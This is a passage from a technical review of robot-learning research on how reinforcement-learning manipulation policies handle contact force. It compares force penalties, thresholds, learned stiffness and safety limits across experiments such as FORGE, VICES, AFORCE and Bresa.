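A policy can also sit at its limits because that maximises its reward. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, connected this behaviour to a result in control theory from the 1950s and 1960s. They consider systems of the form

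ds/dt = f(s) + g(s) a, with −1 ≤ a ≤ 1

where s is the state and a the command. Suppose the reward depends on the state alone, and let p express how much a small change in each part of the state would add to future reward. At each instant, the best command then maximises pᵀg(s) a. This is a straight line in a, so its maximum lies at one end of the range: 1 if pᵀg is positive and −1 if it is negative. Control engineers call such switching between extremes bang-bang control. If the reward subtracts a², the best command is pᵀg/2 whenever that lies within the range, and intermediate commands become worthwhile.

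When an impedance controller starts each step from the measured position, its force is k_p a − k_d v, which is linear in the step a. A reward for finishing early therefore favors the largest step towards the goal. Most training methods create such a reward by discounting later success. Gu and colleagues used a discount of 0.98 per command in simulation. At 20 commands a second, this means a reward that arrives one second later counts for a third less.

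The theory is better at explaining why a policy moves quickly into contact than why it keeps pressing afterward. If a rigid object has stopped the hand and more force would not change the state, pᵀg is zero and every command is equally good. The pressing is then ignored force in the sense used earlier, and the network may continue with the output it learned for the approach. If pushing harder would seat the part sooner, pᵀg is positive and training rewards the force.

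Seyde and colleagues tested how far trained policies follow the theory by restricting four learning algorithms to the two extreme commands on each axis. The restricted policies generally performed about as well as ordinary ones on simulated control tasks. The ordinary policies also chose extreme commands most of the time on several tasks, including ones with a walking figure and a four-legged robot. The experiments support the theory's explanation of saturation, but they provide no evidence about force because the policies drove simulated actuators, not the setpoint of an arm in contact.

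More recent measurements indicate that saturation also depends heavily on the training method. *Direction-Conditioned Policies via Compositional Subgoal Scoring for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured the share of command components that exceeded 95% of the limit after training. On one simulated humanoid task, the share was 0.7% for the paper's own method and 92.3% for the comparison method, and on a difficult pushing task it was 28.6% and 84.0%.

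#### The cost of penalising large commands

In experiments by Seyde and colleagues, penalties on large commands reduced extreme outputs but also discouraged exploration. On tasks with rare rewards, ordinary policies with a penalty stopped exploring and earned no reward, while policies restricted to extreme actions solved the tasks. Robots rewarded only when a part is in place face the same problem.

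A penalty on commands is also a poor substitute for a penalty on force when each command shifts the previous target. In the box example, a policy could move the target to the floor of the box and then output zero, incurring no further penalty while the arm kept pressing with 50 N. A penalty on setpoint error or measured force would continue for as long as the arm pressed.

### Two systems that also limit force

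A force limit can catch excessive forces that occur while the robot is still within its position limits. *Learning Force Control for Contact-rich Manipulation Tasks with Rigid Position-controlled Robots* (Beltran-Hernandez, Petit and colleagues, 2020) included such a limit when training on a UR3e arm. The arm follows position commands rigidly, so the software adds compliance by adjusting the commanded position in response to force sensor readings. The policy runs 20 times a second and the force controller up to 500 times a second.

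Before each movement, the software checks that the arm can reach the commanded pose and that no joint would exceed its speed limit. If either check fails, the robot stays where it is for that step. The force check ends the episode only after the sensor measures a force above the maximum. Beltran-Hernandez and colleagues call the first two checks proactive and the force check reactive.

The delay between checks can matter on a rigid arm. At 20 checks a second, a hand moving at 20 mm/s travels 1 mm between checks. Pressing 1 mm further into a surface with a stiffness of 100,000 N/m would add 100 N if the faster force controller did not soften the contact.

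The published pseudocode also skips the force check whenever a command fails the reach or speed check, because the loop moves straight to the next step. If the code ran as written, a policy that kept sending such commands while pressing on something could keep pressing until the episode timed out, which took 7.5 seconds in simulation. The program that ran on the robot may have done the checks in a different order.

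Beltran-Hernandez and colleagues define a collision as a contact force above the maximum in any direction. In simulation, they trained each of eight versions of the policy with and without a 10-point penalty for a safety violation. The reward favored low contact force in both conditions, so they differed only in the penalty for crossing a limit. Each training session lasted 50,000 steps. The penalty lowered the average number of collisions in all eight versions, but by very different amounts. It reduced the average from 392 to 183 in one version and from 457 to 451 in another.

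The two best versions with the penalty trained on the real arm for 20,000 steps, or about 17 minutes of motion, and both learned two tasks. They averaged 45 and 34 collisions per session when fitting a metal ring over a bolt with 0.2 mm of clearance, and 26 and 4 when inserting a peg into a slightly flexible pulley with 0.05 mm of clearance. The collision counts come from a force sensor, so they are direct evidence that the policies repeatedly exceeded the force limit even though the reward penalised force.

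#### Polishing with a force limit of 25 N

In *CHEQ-ing the Box*, Cramer, Jäschke and Trimpe (2025) trained a Franka Panda arm to polish a curved, 3D-printed bridge. The policy should press with 5 N while moving at 0.05 m/s, and the reward favors forces close to that target. The policy sets the hand's next pose, stiffness and damping. CHEQ, the learning method, blends these commands with a conventional controller's and gives the policy more weight as its value estimates become more certain.

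The safety rules combine several kinds of limit, and violating any of them ends the episode:

- The hand must stay inside a box 0.1 m wide, 0.8 m long and 0.2 m high, with its floor at table height.
- Its orientation must stay within set angles, and its speed below 0.5 m/s.
- The contact force must stay below 25 N.
- The sensor must register no contact when the hand is less than 10 mm above the table, because contact there means that the tool has hit the table instead of the bridge.

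In the earlier example with the protruding part, the rule for the lowest 10 mm would not help, because the part touches the table while the hand is still 40 mm above it. The force limit would help, because it would end the episode at 25 N, half of the 50 N that the box allows. On the real robot, the conventional controller had a vertical stiffness of 900 N/m, so a steady force of 25 N corresponds to a setpoint error of about 28 mm.

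Cramer and colleagues count each episode with a violation as one failure. In simulation, ordinary SAC without enforced limits learned to polish but accumulated more than 6,000 failures. With the limits enforced, SAC did not learn the task effectively and covered less than half of the path in the first 300,000 steps. CHEQ learned under the same limits with 56 failures. On the real robot, CHEQ polished well after eight hours of training, with five failures.

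The limits were not the only reason for the low count. The conventional controller also kept the hand near the right path from the start, and on the real robot it still supplied about 80% of the blended command after those eight hours. The totals combine all the limits, so they do not show how many of the five failures involved a force above 25 N.

### Reports from users

There are few first-hand public reports of an arm pressing on something because its target had settled on a workspace boundary. Web searches targeting the issue trackers of SERL, HIL-SERL and LeRobot, an open-source robot-learning package that includes a version of HIL-SERL, found none. This is only weak evidence that the problem is rare, because such searches can miss individual issues and users may not recognise steady pressing as a fault. The 50 N in the box example is a calculated value that has not been confirmed by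 a reported case.

The closest example is a proposed code change on GitHub, *Fix arm collapse*. According to its description, an arm collapsed because the position steps were so large that the controller reached its effort limits. The change caps each step at 5 mm and about 3 degrees. The proposal concerns an effort limit rather than a workspace boundary, and it doesn't report contact force.

Kim and colleagues added a workspace box to their SO-101 arm to prevent collisions, and they report no pressing against it. They later tightened the box because the robot was wasting time exploring empty space. With the smaller box, training from scratch on the real arm took about 40 minutes to produce a working policy for picking up a cube. They had not tried an impedance controller on this arm, and they list motor current among the inputs to test in future. Hugging Face, which hosts a guide to HIL-SERL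 in LeRobot, offers motor current as an optional input. On an arm without a force sensor, that reading could help a policy distinguish a hand pressing on a table from one merely touching it.

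## FORGE: assembly policies trained with and without a cost on force

A policy that senses the load on its arm can learn to keep that load down, but only if training rewards it for doing so. In *FORGE*, Noseworthy, Tang and colleagues (2024) trained assembly policies with and without a penalty on excess force and ran both kinds on a real Franka Panda. Their trials are the most direct measurement of how hard policies press when the reward doesn't account for force.

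The robot has three tasks. It inserts an 8 mm peg into a socket with 0.5 mm of clearance, places a gear on a shaft so that its teeth mesh with the gears beside it, and starts an M16 nut on a bolt. Its estimate of where the fixed part lies can be wrong by up to 5 mm, ten times the peg's clearance, so the arm has to touch the part and search sideways until the pieces line up. But too much force makes the held part slip in the gripper.

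The policy sends 15 commands a second to an impedance controller running at 1,000 Hz. The policy's inputs include an estimate of the contact force, which the software calculates from the torque sensors in the Panda's joints.

### A force ceiling hidden from the policy

Each command specifies a target position relative to the fixed part. The software clips the target to within a distance λ of the hand, much as SERL limits its setpoint error, so the steady force from a spring of stiffness k_p cannot exceed λk_p. Between training episodes, k_p varies randomly from 400 to 800 N/m and λ from 16 to 25 mm, so the force limit ranges from 0.016 × 400 = 6.4 N to 0.025 × 800 = 20 N.

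The policy receives neither number. A target 10 mm below a surface produces 4 N in one episode and 8 N in another, so the policy cannot learn one depth that always gives the right force and must instead adjust the target based on the measured force. An engineer can therefore also deploy it without carefully tuning the controller. Training also varies the friction between parts and imitates joint friction by adding a "dead zone" of up to 5 N in which commanded forces have no effect.

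The penalty on force is

R = −β max(0, ‖F‖ − F_th)

where F is the simulated contact force and F_th is a threshold. Forces below the threshold cost nothing. Each episode draws a threshold between 5 and 10 N and gives it to the policy as an input, so an operator can later choose a different one without retraining. The weight β is 0.2 for the peg and 0.05 for the gear and nut. Pressing 5 N above the threshold therefore costs 1 point per command with the peg, as much as the bonus for completing the task, but only 0.25 points with the gear or nut.

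### Forces on the real arm

The main experiment had 855 real-world trials, 45 for each combination of task and policy. The baseline policies were trained without force readings, the force penalty or randomised dynamics. The no-penalty policies kept the force readings and the randomisation, and were tested at two stiffnesses. FORGE ran at 600 N/m, the middle of its training range. Noseworthy and colleagues built their own version of IndustReal, which kept the accumulating position steps but sent 15 commands a second instead of 60.

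| Policy | Peg, mean force | Gear, success | Gear, mean force | Gear, peak force | Nut, success | Nut, mean force | Nut, peak force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORGE | 5.5 N | 98% | 8.0 N | 15.1 N | 69% | 7.8 N | 14.5 N |
| No penalty, 400 N/m | 6.9 N | 82% | 6.5 N | 11.0 N | – | – | – |
| No penalty, 600 N/m | 10.7 N | 73% | 9.5 N | 15.7 N | – | – | – |
| Baseline | 11.8 N | 69% | 11.7 N | 18.3 N | 40% | 10.5 N | 17.3 N |
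| IndustReal | 9.5 N | 87% | 9.8 N | 20.5 N | 36% | 12.6 N | 22.3 N |

With the peg, FORGE succeeded in 84% of trials with an average peak force of 12.8 N. The baseline succeeded in 64% with a peak of 17.9 N, and IndustReal in 82% with a peak of 21.2 N. The nut results do not include the policies trained without a force penalty. They come from the best of three trained policies, because some policies that worked in simulation failed on the robot.

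IndustReal had the highest peak forces in all three tasks. Its policies train with a soft controller that can apply at most about 3 N in simulation, according to Noseworthy and colleagues, but the stiffness used on the original IndustReal robot allowed 15 N or more. The policies therefore never experienced in training the larger forces they could produce on the real arm. The mean forces are harder to compare because FORGE stops when it predicts success, whereas IndustReal runs for a fixed time, on average 6.6 seconds past success with the peg. IndustReal's mean may therefore include pressing on a part that is already seated.

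A second experiment varied the stiffness of the real controller over five levels across the training range. Each policy had nine trials with the peg at each level, with a force threshold of 7.5 N. The mean force of the IndustReal policies rose with stiffness, while FORGE's stayed low throughout. The forces from a version of FORGE without force readings varied widely from trial to trial and often exceeded the threshold at the higher stiffnesses. The policy apparently needed force readings, as well as experience with many controllers, to identify which kind it was using.

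### Exploited or merely unpenalised?

Dividing each no-penalty policy's mean force by the stiffness gives a rough setpoint error. For the peg, the error is 17 mm at 400 N/m and 18 mm at 600 N/m, and for the gear it is 16 mm at both. These policies held their targets at about the same depth at both stiffnesses, so the force rose roughly in proportion to the stiffness.

That depth was also close to the maximum the software allowed. In the stiffness experiment, varying the stiffness over a range of 400 N/m changed the largest available force by 8 N, which implies a λ of 20 mm. If the main experiment used the same value, the no-penalty policies pressed the peg with almost 90% of the available spring force on average. FORGE's figure at 600 N/m was 46%. These estimates ignore friction and treat the whole force as acting along one axis.

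A policy could settle near the limit because pressing earned more reward or because pressing was not penalized. There is no sign in the real trials that pressing helped. At 600 N/m, gear trials lasted about 3.1 seconds with or without the force penalty, and the policy trained without it succeeded less often. But the policies learned in simulation, where pressing may have increased the reward. The reward rises as the held part gets closer to its goal, and a part under steady downward pressure drops into place as soon as it lines up.

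One way to test whether the extra force earned reward would be to compare policies trained with and without the force penalty in simulation, scoring them on the position rewards alone. If the policies trained without the penalty scored higher, the extra force was earning them reward. FORGE does not report this comparison. Its data show that the peg and gear tasks did not need the extra force and that training did not remove it until force was penalized. In the terms used earlier, it was at least ignored force, but we don't know whether it was also rewarded.

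In the gear trials, the policy trained without the force penalty and run at a stiffness of 400 N/m had lower mean and peak forces than FORGE. It succeeded in 82% of trials, compared with 98% for FORGE, so lower force alone does not explain FORGE's higher success rate. The penalty may have taught FORGE when to ease off as well as how hard to press.

### Peaks above the threshold

The threshold does not bound the force, because a policy can exceed it when the rest of the reward makes up for the penalty. Noseworthy and colleagues do not state which threshold they used in the main experiment. The highest threshold in training was 10 N, and FORGE's average peak forces were 12.8 N with the peg, 14.5 N with the nut and 15.1 N with the gear. If the threshold was within the training range, the average peak exceeded it in all three tasks. The mean forces were below 10 N, but those for the gear and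 nut were above the 7.5 N threshold used in the stiffness experiment.

At a stiffness of 600 N/m, the force penalty lowered the average peak force in the gear task from 15.7 to 15.1 N, a difference within the measurement's uncertainty. In the peg task, it lowered the average peak from 16.6 to 12.8 N. The penalty was weighted four times as heavily in the peg task, which may be why it had more effect there, though the tasks also differ in other ways.

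The peaks also exceeded 12 N, the most the spring could steadily apply along one axis at 600 N/m if λ was 20 mm. Impacts could account for the difference, as could the spring pushing along several axes at once.

### A buckle that needs 15 N

Some tasks fail if the threshold is too low. Noseworthy and colleagues trained a policy to close a snap-fit buckle, which takes 15 N. To find a suitable threshold, they started at 7.5 N and added 5 N for each further attempt until the policy predicted that the buckle had closed.

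The buckle closed in all 10 runs. In nine of them it closed on the third attempt, when the force threshold was 17.5 N. In the other it closed on the second attempt, when the threshold was 12.5 N, so the policy must have exceeded the threshold by at least 2.5 N. In two runs the policy failed to recognise that it had succeeded.

When the researchers set a high threshold from the start and varied the starting position more, success fell to 6 out of 10. They attribute the failures to the part slipping in an unstable grip. The buckle needs gentle contact until its halves line up and then a hard push, so no single threshold suits both stages.

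### A reflex beneath the policy

FORGE includes a force penalty when training each task. *Learning Reflexive Behavior for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (Nguyen, Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the penalty in a separate "reflex" policy between the source of commands and the joint controller. The commands can come from a script, a person or another learned policy. Fifty times a second, the reflex policy receives the commanded hand pose, half a second of joint and hand positions, and the gap between each joint's target and its measured position. It outputs new joint targets as steps from the measured positions. It has no force reading, but it can infer the load from that gap, which *PolicyIK* also uses as an input.

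Training uses three simple virtual contacts: a spring that pulls the hand towards a point, a plane that resists being pushed into, and a rail that allows movement along one line. The reward encourages the policy to follow a command only as far as a force threshold permits. Suppose the plane has a stiffness of 1,000 N/m, the threshold is 10 N and the command lies 30 mm below the plane. Reaching the command would take 30 N, so the reward sets the goal 10 mm below the plane. It favors a contact force of 9 N, with a steeper penalty above 10 N.

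In the first test, a two-armed robot lifted a 1 kg box by its sides. The script deliberately placed each hand's target inside the box, at five depths from 7.5 to 17.5 cm. The reflex policy lifted the box at every depth. A conventional controller, which sent the commanded positions straight to the joints, lifted it at the four shallowest, but at 17.5 cm the arms vibrated strongly and the lift failed. In simulation, the reflex policy kept the force on each palm at or below its 2 N threshold. The real robot had no force or torque sensors, so the hardware evidence is indirect. The gap between target and actual joint positions stayed below 12° with the reflex policy but grew with depth under the conventional controller.

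For peg insertion, Nguyen and colleagues trained a second policy to command the reflex policy, using FORGE's method with a threshold of 10 N. They trained another policy to command the conventional controller, so the comparison is between complete systems. The table shows the results of 50 trials per row on a real arm, with 0.02 mm of clearance. The forces are estimates from the motor currents.

| Error in hole position | Execution layer | Success | Mean force | Highest force in any trial |
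|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 mm | Reflex | 58% | 7.4 N | 34.0 N |
| 0 mm | Conventional | 22% | 18.9 N | 54.4 N |
| 2 mm | Reflex | 56% | 7.6 N | 32.7 N |
| 2 mm | Conventional | 18% | 17.4 N | 73.9 N |

With an error of 5 mm, the reflex system succeeded in 36% of trials and the conventional one in none. The reflex system's force reached 40 N at that error, four times the threshold, so the threshold clearly did not cap the force. FORGE's peaks are averages over trials, so they look lower than a maximum over 50 trials would. With 0.1 mm of clearance, the reflex system succeeded in every trial at errors of 0 and 2 mm, and its mean forces stayed below 7 N at every error tested. At both clearances, most failures happened after the peg had entered the hole and jammed.

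Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether a softer conventional controller could match the reflex policy. In simulation, a tool followed rough surfaces along a path 15 to 45 mm below their nominal height. The reflex policy kept the force below 7.4 N for 95% of the contact time, about as well as a controller that regulates force directly along a chosen axis. They scaled the stiffness of two position-based controllers from a quarter to twice its normal value, and no setting combined the reflex policy's low force with its accuracy in free space.

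The reflex policy yields to contact only when a separate input switches it into a compliant mode. In the insertion task, the commanding policy controls that input, so it could in principle turn the compliant mode off if its reward favored pressing harder.

### Choosing force directly, and choosing the limit

Another approach lets the policy command forces as well as positions. In *Learning Hybrid-Control Policies for High-Precision In-Contact Manipulation Under Uncertainty*, Brown, Hollinger and Lee (2026) trained policies that choose between position and force control separately for each direction of movement. Training does not penalize force directly, but an episode ends if the simulated peg breaks, which happens at 10 N.

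The policies learned to move by position in free space and then regulate the downward force while searching for the hole. In simulation, they broke no pegs in 500 trials, while position-only policies broke 1.6%. The new policies nonetheless applied more force on average, 2.7 N against 1.9 N, so a low average force does not guarantee that a part won't break. Brown and colleagues observed that position-only policies repeatedly made and broke contact, whereas the new policies slid the peg under steady pressure. In more than 1,600 real insertions, the new policies applied up to about 30% less force than policies that adjust their own stiffness. At the largest position error, they succeeded in 68% of trials, compared with 33% for position-only policies.

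FORGE's three tasks are now a common simulated test, and *Seeing Through the Displaced Frame* (2026) uses them unchanged. He and Deng tested whether a policy uses the force limit it receives. In a simulated insertion with a limit of 6.5 N, the tightest in training, a policy that received the limit completed the task without exceeding it in 36.9% of trials, compared with 3.1% for an otherwise identical policy that did not receive it. Over a wider mix of limits and conditions, the first policy scored 86% and the second 82%, so receiving the limit helped most when it was tight.

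Raising the threshold until a task succeeds, as with the buckle, suits sturdy parts but could destroy a fragile one. In *FORGE-plus*, Rah and Oh (2026) had a language model choose the threshold in advance from a description of the object. In their simulation, plastic gears broke at about 38 N on average. With the model's threshold of 10 N, every insertion succeeded and no gears broke, although the peak force averaged 14.9 N. When the threshold was set 5 N below each gear's breaking force, half of them broke.

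The software capped the commanded force at the threshold, but the arm's motion raised the contact force up to about 1.5 times higher, so a safe threshold has to leave room for overshoot. In a separate test with a gear that had slipped in the gripper, raising the threshold by a quarter after each failure broke 24 of 25 gears. *Seeing Through the Displaced Frame* points out that FORGE-plus removes the position error present in FORGE's training, so these results do not cover a robot searching for a part whose position is uncertain.

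*From Documented Strengths to Force Limits* (2026) derives the threshold from the strength of the material instead. In eight simulated insertions, with strength estimates of 7.82 and 9.74 N, the peak force was always between 7.55 and 7.62 N. This was below both limits, so the policy never had to press more gently to respect the lower one.

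## Wiping and insertion: policies that also choose the stiffness

FORGE varied the controller's stiffness between training episodes without giving the policy its value. In other designs, the policy sets the stiffness along with each new target, so it can make the controller stiff where the task needs accuracy and soft where contact is likely. But the force then depends on the product of two learned outputs, and limiting each one separately may still allow too much force.

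### The ceiling on a product

If the policy can choose any stiffness up to K_max, and software keeps the setpoint error within e_max, the steady spring force is at most

F_max = K_max × e_max

Cufino, Mariniello and colleagues (2026) derive a ceiling of this form in *Intent-guided Adaptive Stiffening for Visuomotor Policies under Unknown Resistance* and conclude that both stiffness and error need an upper bound. They consider the bound on error more critical, partly because the energy stored in the spring grows with the square of the error.

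The settings in *Bresa* (Zhang, Solak and Ajoudani, 2025) show how a permitted step and a permitted stiffness can together produce too much force. The policy moves a peg-shaped tool through a maze by touch. Each command sets a step of up to 30 mm along each of two horizontal axes and a stiffness between 300 and 1,000 N/m, and the contact force must stay below 30 N. The table gives the steady force when the maze completely blocks the step.

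| Blocked step | 300 N/m | 1,000 N/m |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm along one axis | 3 N | 10 N |
| 30 mm along one axis | 9 N | 30 N |
| 30 mm along both axes, into a corner | 13 N | 42 N |

A full step at low stiffness stays well below the force limit, as does a short step at high stiffness. The largest step at the highest stiffness reaches the limit when it is along one axis and exceeds it when every axis is at its maximum, although a range check would accept both the step and the stiffness.

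To prevent this with separate limits, an engineer would have to cut the largest step to 21 mm along each axis, even when the arm is soft. Limiting the product of stiffness and setpoint error is less restrictive. The software can cap the setpoint error at the permitted force divided by the current stiffness. For a permitted force of 30 N, the cap is 30 mm at 1,000 N/m and 100 mm at 300 N/m. SHaRe-RL's limit on the commanded force would also work.

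A policy that controls stiffness can also raise the force without moving the target. If the tool presses on a wall with a 30 mm error at 300 N/m, the force is 9 N. Raising the stiffness to 1,000 N/m increases the force to 30 N, and clipping the reference at 30 mm would not prevent this.

The ceiling also depends on posture if the controller multiplies its gains by the arm's inertia, as in the work of Martín-Martín and colleagues. A gain of 300 per second squared gives a stiffness of 900 N/m in a posture where the effective mass is 3 kg, and 1,500 N/m in one where it is 5 kg. The same 20 mm error produces 18 N in the first posture and 30 N in the second.

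### Wiping with a 40 N threshold

Martín-Martín and colleagues call their design VICES, for variable impedance control in end-effector space. The policy sets the hand's target pose and the stiffness and damping in each direction. They compared it with policies that commanded joint torques, velocities, positions, or positions with adjustable stiffness, and with policies that commanded hand poses at a fixed low, medium or high stiffness.

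In the wiping task, a simulated arm cleaned a table of unknown height with a soft tool. The stain was made of pieces 1 mm thick, so the tool had to press on the table to remove them. Most of the reward came from removing pieces, and the penalty for exceeding the 40 N payload was small.

VICES policies learned fastest and earned the most reward, which the researchers attribute to smaller penalties for excessive force. These policies pressed with 28 N on average. Policies with other kinds of command either pressed harder on average or pressed too lightly to clean the table, but the paper gives no figures for them, so it is unclear how much choosing the stiffness reduced the force. The penalty was the same at 10 N as at 39 N, so there was little incentive in training to reduce the force further once it was below the threshold.

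Adjustable stiffness mattered less for opening a door. A policy with a fixed medium stiffness earned about as much reward as VICES by the end of training and learned faster, because that stiffness already suited the door's friction.

The best wiping policy then ran on a real robot without retraining or direct force sensing. The researchers set the arm to stop if it exceeded its payload. The robot cleaned more than three-quarters of the marked line in 8 of 10 trials. In one of the failures, the arm moved abruptly and triggered the stop, so the stop was still needed despite the penalty in training.

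#### Contact away from the hand

Zhu, Kang and Chen (2022), in *A Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning Framework for Contact-Rich Robot Manipulation*, trained a similar wiping policy. The policy set the target, stiffness and damping, and earned a small reward for touching the table with less than 40 N. On a real Panda, the tool pressed on a whiteboard with at most about 5 N, and a controller based on VICES gave similar results. These forces are far below the 28 N average in the earlier simulation. Both rewards used a 40 N threshold, so the threshold alone does not determine how hard a policy presses.

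Zhu and colleagues also tested contact with the arm itself. They put a piece of black foam on the whiteboard, which caused the policy to move the arm right by mistake and hit a plastic bottle that someone was holding. The VICES-based controller crushed the bottle noticeably. When they replaced the bottle with a force gauge, they measured about three times as much force with the VICES-based controller as with their own.

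The policy's stiffness settings apply to the hand, so a policy that has learned to wipe gently can still push hard with the robot's elbow. When the controller detects unexpected torque at the joints, it removes the part of the arm's posture control that pushes against the obstacle.

### A penalty that did not bring the force down

A later wiping experiment gave nearly the opposite result for learned stiffness. *Learning Robotic Manipulation Skills Using an Adaptive Force-Impedance Action Space* (Ulmer, Aljalbout and colleagues, 2021) introduced AFORCE, in which the policy chooses a target and, for wiping, a desired contact force. A fixed rule adjusts the stiffness 500 times a second in simulation, and a separate force controller applies up to 50 N.

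The simulated tool removed marks only when it pressed with 15 to 60 N of force. Above 60 N, it incurred a penalty that grew with the excess force. The table compares AFORCE with a fixed low stiffness and with policies that set their own stiffness. The penalty figures are from training.

| Control method | Episodes with a penalty | Average penalty per episode | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFORCE | 12% | 17.76 | 437 |
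| Fixed low stiffness with force control | – | 17.16 | 264 |
| Learned stiffness | Over 75% | Over 400 | 178 |
| Learned stiffness with force control | Over 75% | Over 400 | 178 |

The policies that set their own stiffness never learned a workable way to wipe. They chose high stiffness during training, which produced large forces on contact. Adding a force controller did not help, because it could not hold the desired force at such high stiffness, even when the policy had chosen a suitable force. In the door task, the average penalty was 149 for learned stiffness and 25 for AFORCE.

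Training heavily penalised the high force in the wiping task, and pressing that hard also stopped the tool from cleaning. The force stayed high because the policies failed to learn the task. Ulmer and colleagues used a different learning algorithm and different force thresholds from Martín-Martín and colleagues, so the two experiments do not show which difference caused the failure.

The fixed low stiffness had the smallest average penalty but often slid over the table without full contact. AFORCE did better by changing the stiffness according to

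rate of change of K = β|e| − γ

where e is the setpoint error when the arm is still, β sets how quickly error raises the stiffness, and γ steadily lowers it. The arm therefore softens when it tracks its target well and stiffens when it lags behind.

If an obstacle stops the arm and the error stays above γ/β, the stiffness and the force keep rising. This resembles windup, except that the stiffness grows instead of an integral term. The published rule doesn't limit stiffness, so an engineer would have to add a limit. Ulmer and colleagues tested AFORCE on a real arm only with a scripted wiping plan, so the penalty figures for learned policies all come from simulation.

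### A table at an unknown height

Adjustable stiffness should help most when the exact location of first contact is uncertain, because the policy can approach with low stiffness and increase it after contact.

In *Learning Variable Impedance Control for Contact Sensitive Tasks*, Bogdanovic, Khadiv and Righetti (2019) compared three kinds of policy on a simulated KUKA arm that traced circles on a table while pressing down with a constant force. The first commanded joint torques, the second commanded joint positions at a fixed stiffness, and the third commanded both joint positions and stiffness. The table's height varied over a 20 cm range between episodes. All three policies received the measured force at the hand and earned more reward when it was close to the desired value.

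The policies with variable stiffness scored best, and their advantage was clearest when the table height varied. In a representative run, their contact force was smooth and the hand stayed on the table. With fixed stiffness the force oscillated rapidly, and with torque commands the hand repeatedly lost contact. The paper describes the shape of these force traces but does not report average or peak forces.

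The soft approach was more directly visible in a one-legged hopping robot. In simulation, the policy lowered the robot's stiffness to the minimum just before landing and raised it sharply to push off again. The reward for this task penalised large forces on the robot.

A policy that sets both the setpoint and the stiffness can produce the same force in many ways. It could produce 20 N from a 67 mm position error at 300 N/m or a 20 mm error at 1,000 N/m. The softer setting is worse if the surface suddenly gives way, because its virtual spring has stored 0.67 joules instead of 0.2 and pulls the hand farther, but the stiffer setting is worse if the surface is closer than expected.

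Bogdanovic and colleagues found that their hopping policy sometimes combined distant targets with low stiffness. To discourage this, they penalized the squared distance between each target and the position the robot reached one command later. The targets moved closer to the robot's actual path, and the policy controlled force mainly through stiffness. With a fixed stiffness, the penalty changed almost nothing, because the policy could press only by moving the target away from the path.

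This penalty differs from a penalty on force. If contact holds the arm still, doubling the stiffness and halving the error cuts the penalty to a quarter of its value but leaves the force unchanged.

### Learned limits in a maze

*SRL-VIC* (Zhang, Solak and colleagues, 2024) separated the effect of learned stiffness from that of a safety mechanism. A simulated Panda arm pushed a tool through a maze containing heavy balls, using the same step and stiffness ranges as Bresa, a later system based on SRL-VIC. Exceeding a force threshold incurred a penalty and ended the episode.

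Before the arm carries out an action, a safety network predicts the risk of crossing the threshold. If the risk is too high, a recovery policy takes over. The predicted risk rose with both step size and stiffness, the two factors in the force ceiling.

In training, the robot crossed the force threshold least often with a soft, fixed stiffness of 300 N/m and the safety mechanism, but it got stuck behind the balls. With learned stiffness and the safety mechanism, it crossed the threshold second least often and completed the maze most often. It crossed the threshold more often both with a fixed stiffness of 1,000 N/m and the mechanism, and with learned stiffness alone.

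The learned policy stiffened when it met obstacles. On the real arm, stiffness and contact force were both higher where the maze contained loose bolts. Stiffening makes sense when the tool has to push bolts aside, but it would be the wrong response to a trapped hand.

Bresa checks the predicted risk throughout each movement, not only before it starts. If the risk rises too high, a learned reflex interrupts the movement and the recovery policy takes over. The random moves collected to pre-train the risk network show why some such limit is needed. Of 50,000 moves, 6,034 produced forces above 30 N, even though small steps were more common.

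Over 500 training episodes in simulation, Bresa averaged 165.6 force violations and 81.6 successes, compared with 271.1 violations and 10.5 successes when the system checked the risk only once per decision. Each violation ended its episode, so about a third of Bresa's episodes still ended because of excessive force. The best trained policy exceeded the force limit in 2 of 200 simulated tests. After further training, it completed all 10 runs on a real Franka arm without a violation, including some in which a person pushed the arm with a stick.

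Cufino and colleagues also increase stiffness when a robot meets resistance, but they use a rule in the controller below the policy. If the arm moves much more slowly than the policy commands, the controller stiffens along the intended direction of motion and stays soft in other directions. It keeps the added stiffness while the arm advances and releases it when the policy stops commanding that motion.

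In two real tasks, unscrewing a bottle cap and sliding a part along a groove, this raised success from 52% to 90%. The peak force outside the intended direction was 61% lower than with a controller that was stiff in every direction. The rule allows more force along the intended direction by design.

### Insertion and the case for penalising force

Insertion experiments give the closest comparison between policies that set their own stiffness and policies that do not. Brown and colleagues trained both kinds in the breakable-peg experiments described earlier. In simulation, the policies that set their own stiffness pressed with 2.0 N on average and broke 1.4% of pegs, while the position-only policies pressed with 1.9 N and broke 1.6%. These differences are well within the variation between training runs.

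On the real arm, the average forces were again similar, but the learned-stiffness policy had the highest maximum forces of any policy tested.

A policy that selects force control commands a force directly, so there is no product of stiffness and position error to bound. However, in free space, where nothing pushes back, force control can make the arm accelerate dangerously. Brown and colleagues therefore added a training term that encouraged force control only during contact. Without it, their main method's success rate in simulation fell from 97% to 82%, and peg breakages rose from zero to 8.2%.

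He and Deng tested how much their insertion policy benefited from adjusting its stiffness. The controller clipped each requested gain to one of three permitted ranges. On average, the policy requested a gain of about 1,550, whichever range applied. Replacing its requests with a constant 1,550, still clipped to the range, made no statistically significant difference. But fixing the gain at the middle of each range reduced success under the force limit, by 14 percentage points in the harder conditions. The policy had therefore learned a good gain but benefited little from varying it during the insertion. When the force limit changed, the policy mainly changed how fast it advanced the peg.

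All but one of these reinforcement-learning experiments penalised contact force, rewarded a desired force, or ended the episode at a force limit, as did CHEQ's polishing experiment. The exception is a test in which Brown and colleagues trained policies with unbreakable pegs, which gave the policies no incentive to press gently. Learned stiffness improved success when the hole's position was uncertain, but they did not report the contact forces, so it is unclear whether the policies used adjustable stiffness to press more gently anyway.

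The available evidence suggests that letting a policy choose its stiffness does not by itself prevent unintended forces. Learned stiffness did not reduce the average force in the insertion comparison, and in the maze it exceeded the force limit more often than a fixed soft spring did. It did improve contact in the wiping and circle-tracing tasks, but the reward in those tasks included force. The failed policies in the AFORCE comparison show that a force penalty may not be enough either, so a policy that sets its own stiffness still needs a limit on the resulting force.

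## Policies trained from demonstrations: force carried by the gap between command and position

When a policy learns by imitation, the gap between commanded and actual position in the demonstrations is the intended way to apply force, and a policy that fails to reproduce it may be unable to do the task. Imitation training normally scores how closely the policy reproduces the commands, not the resulting force, so the policy can copy the same gap in situations where it produces a different force.

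### Why ALOHA records the leader arm

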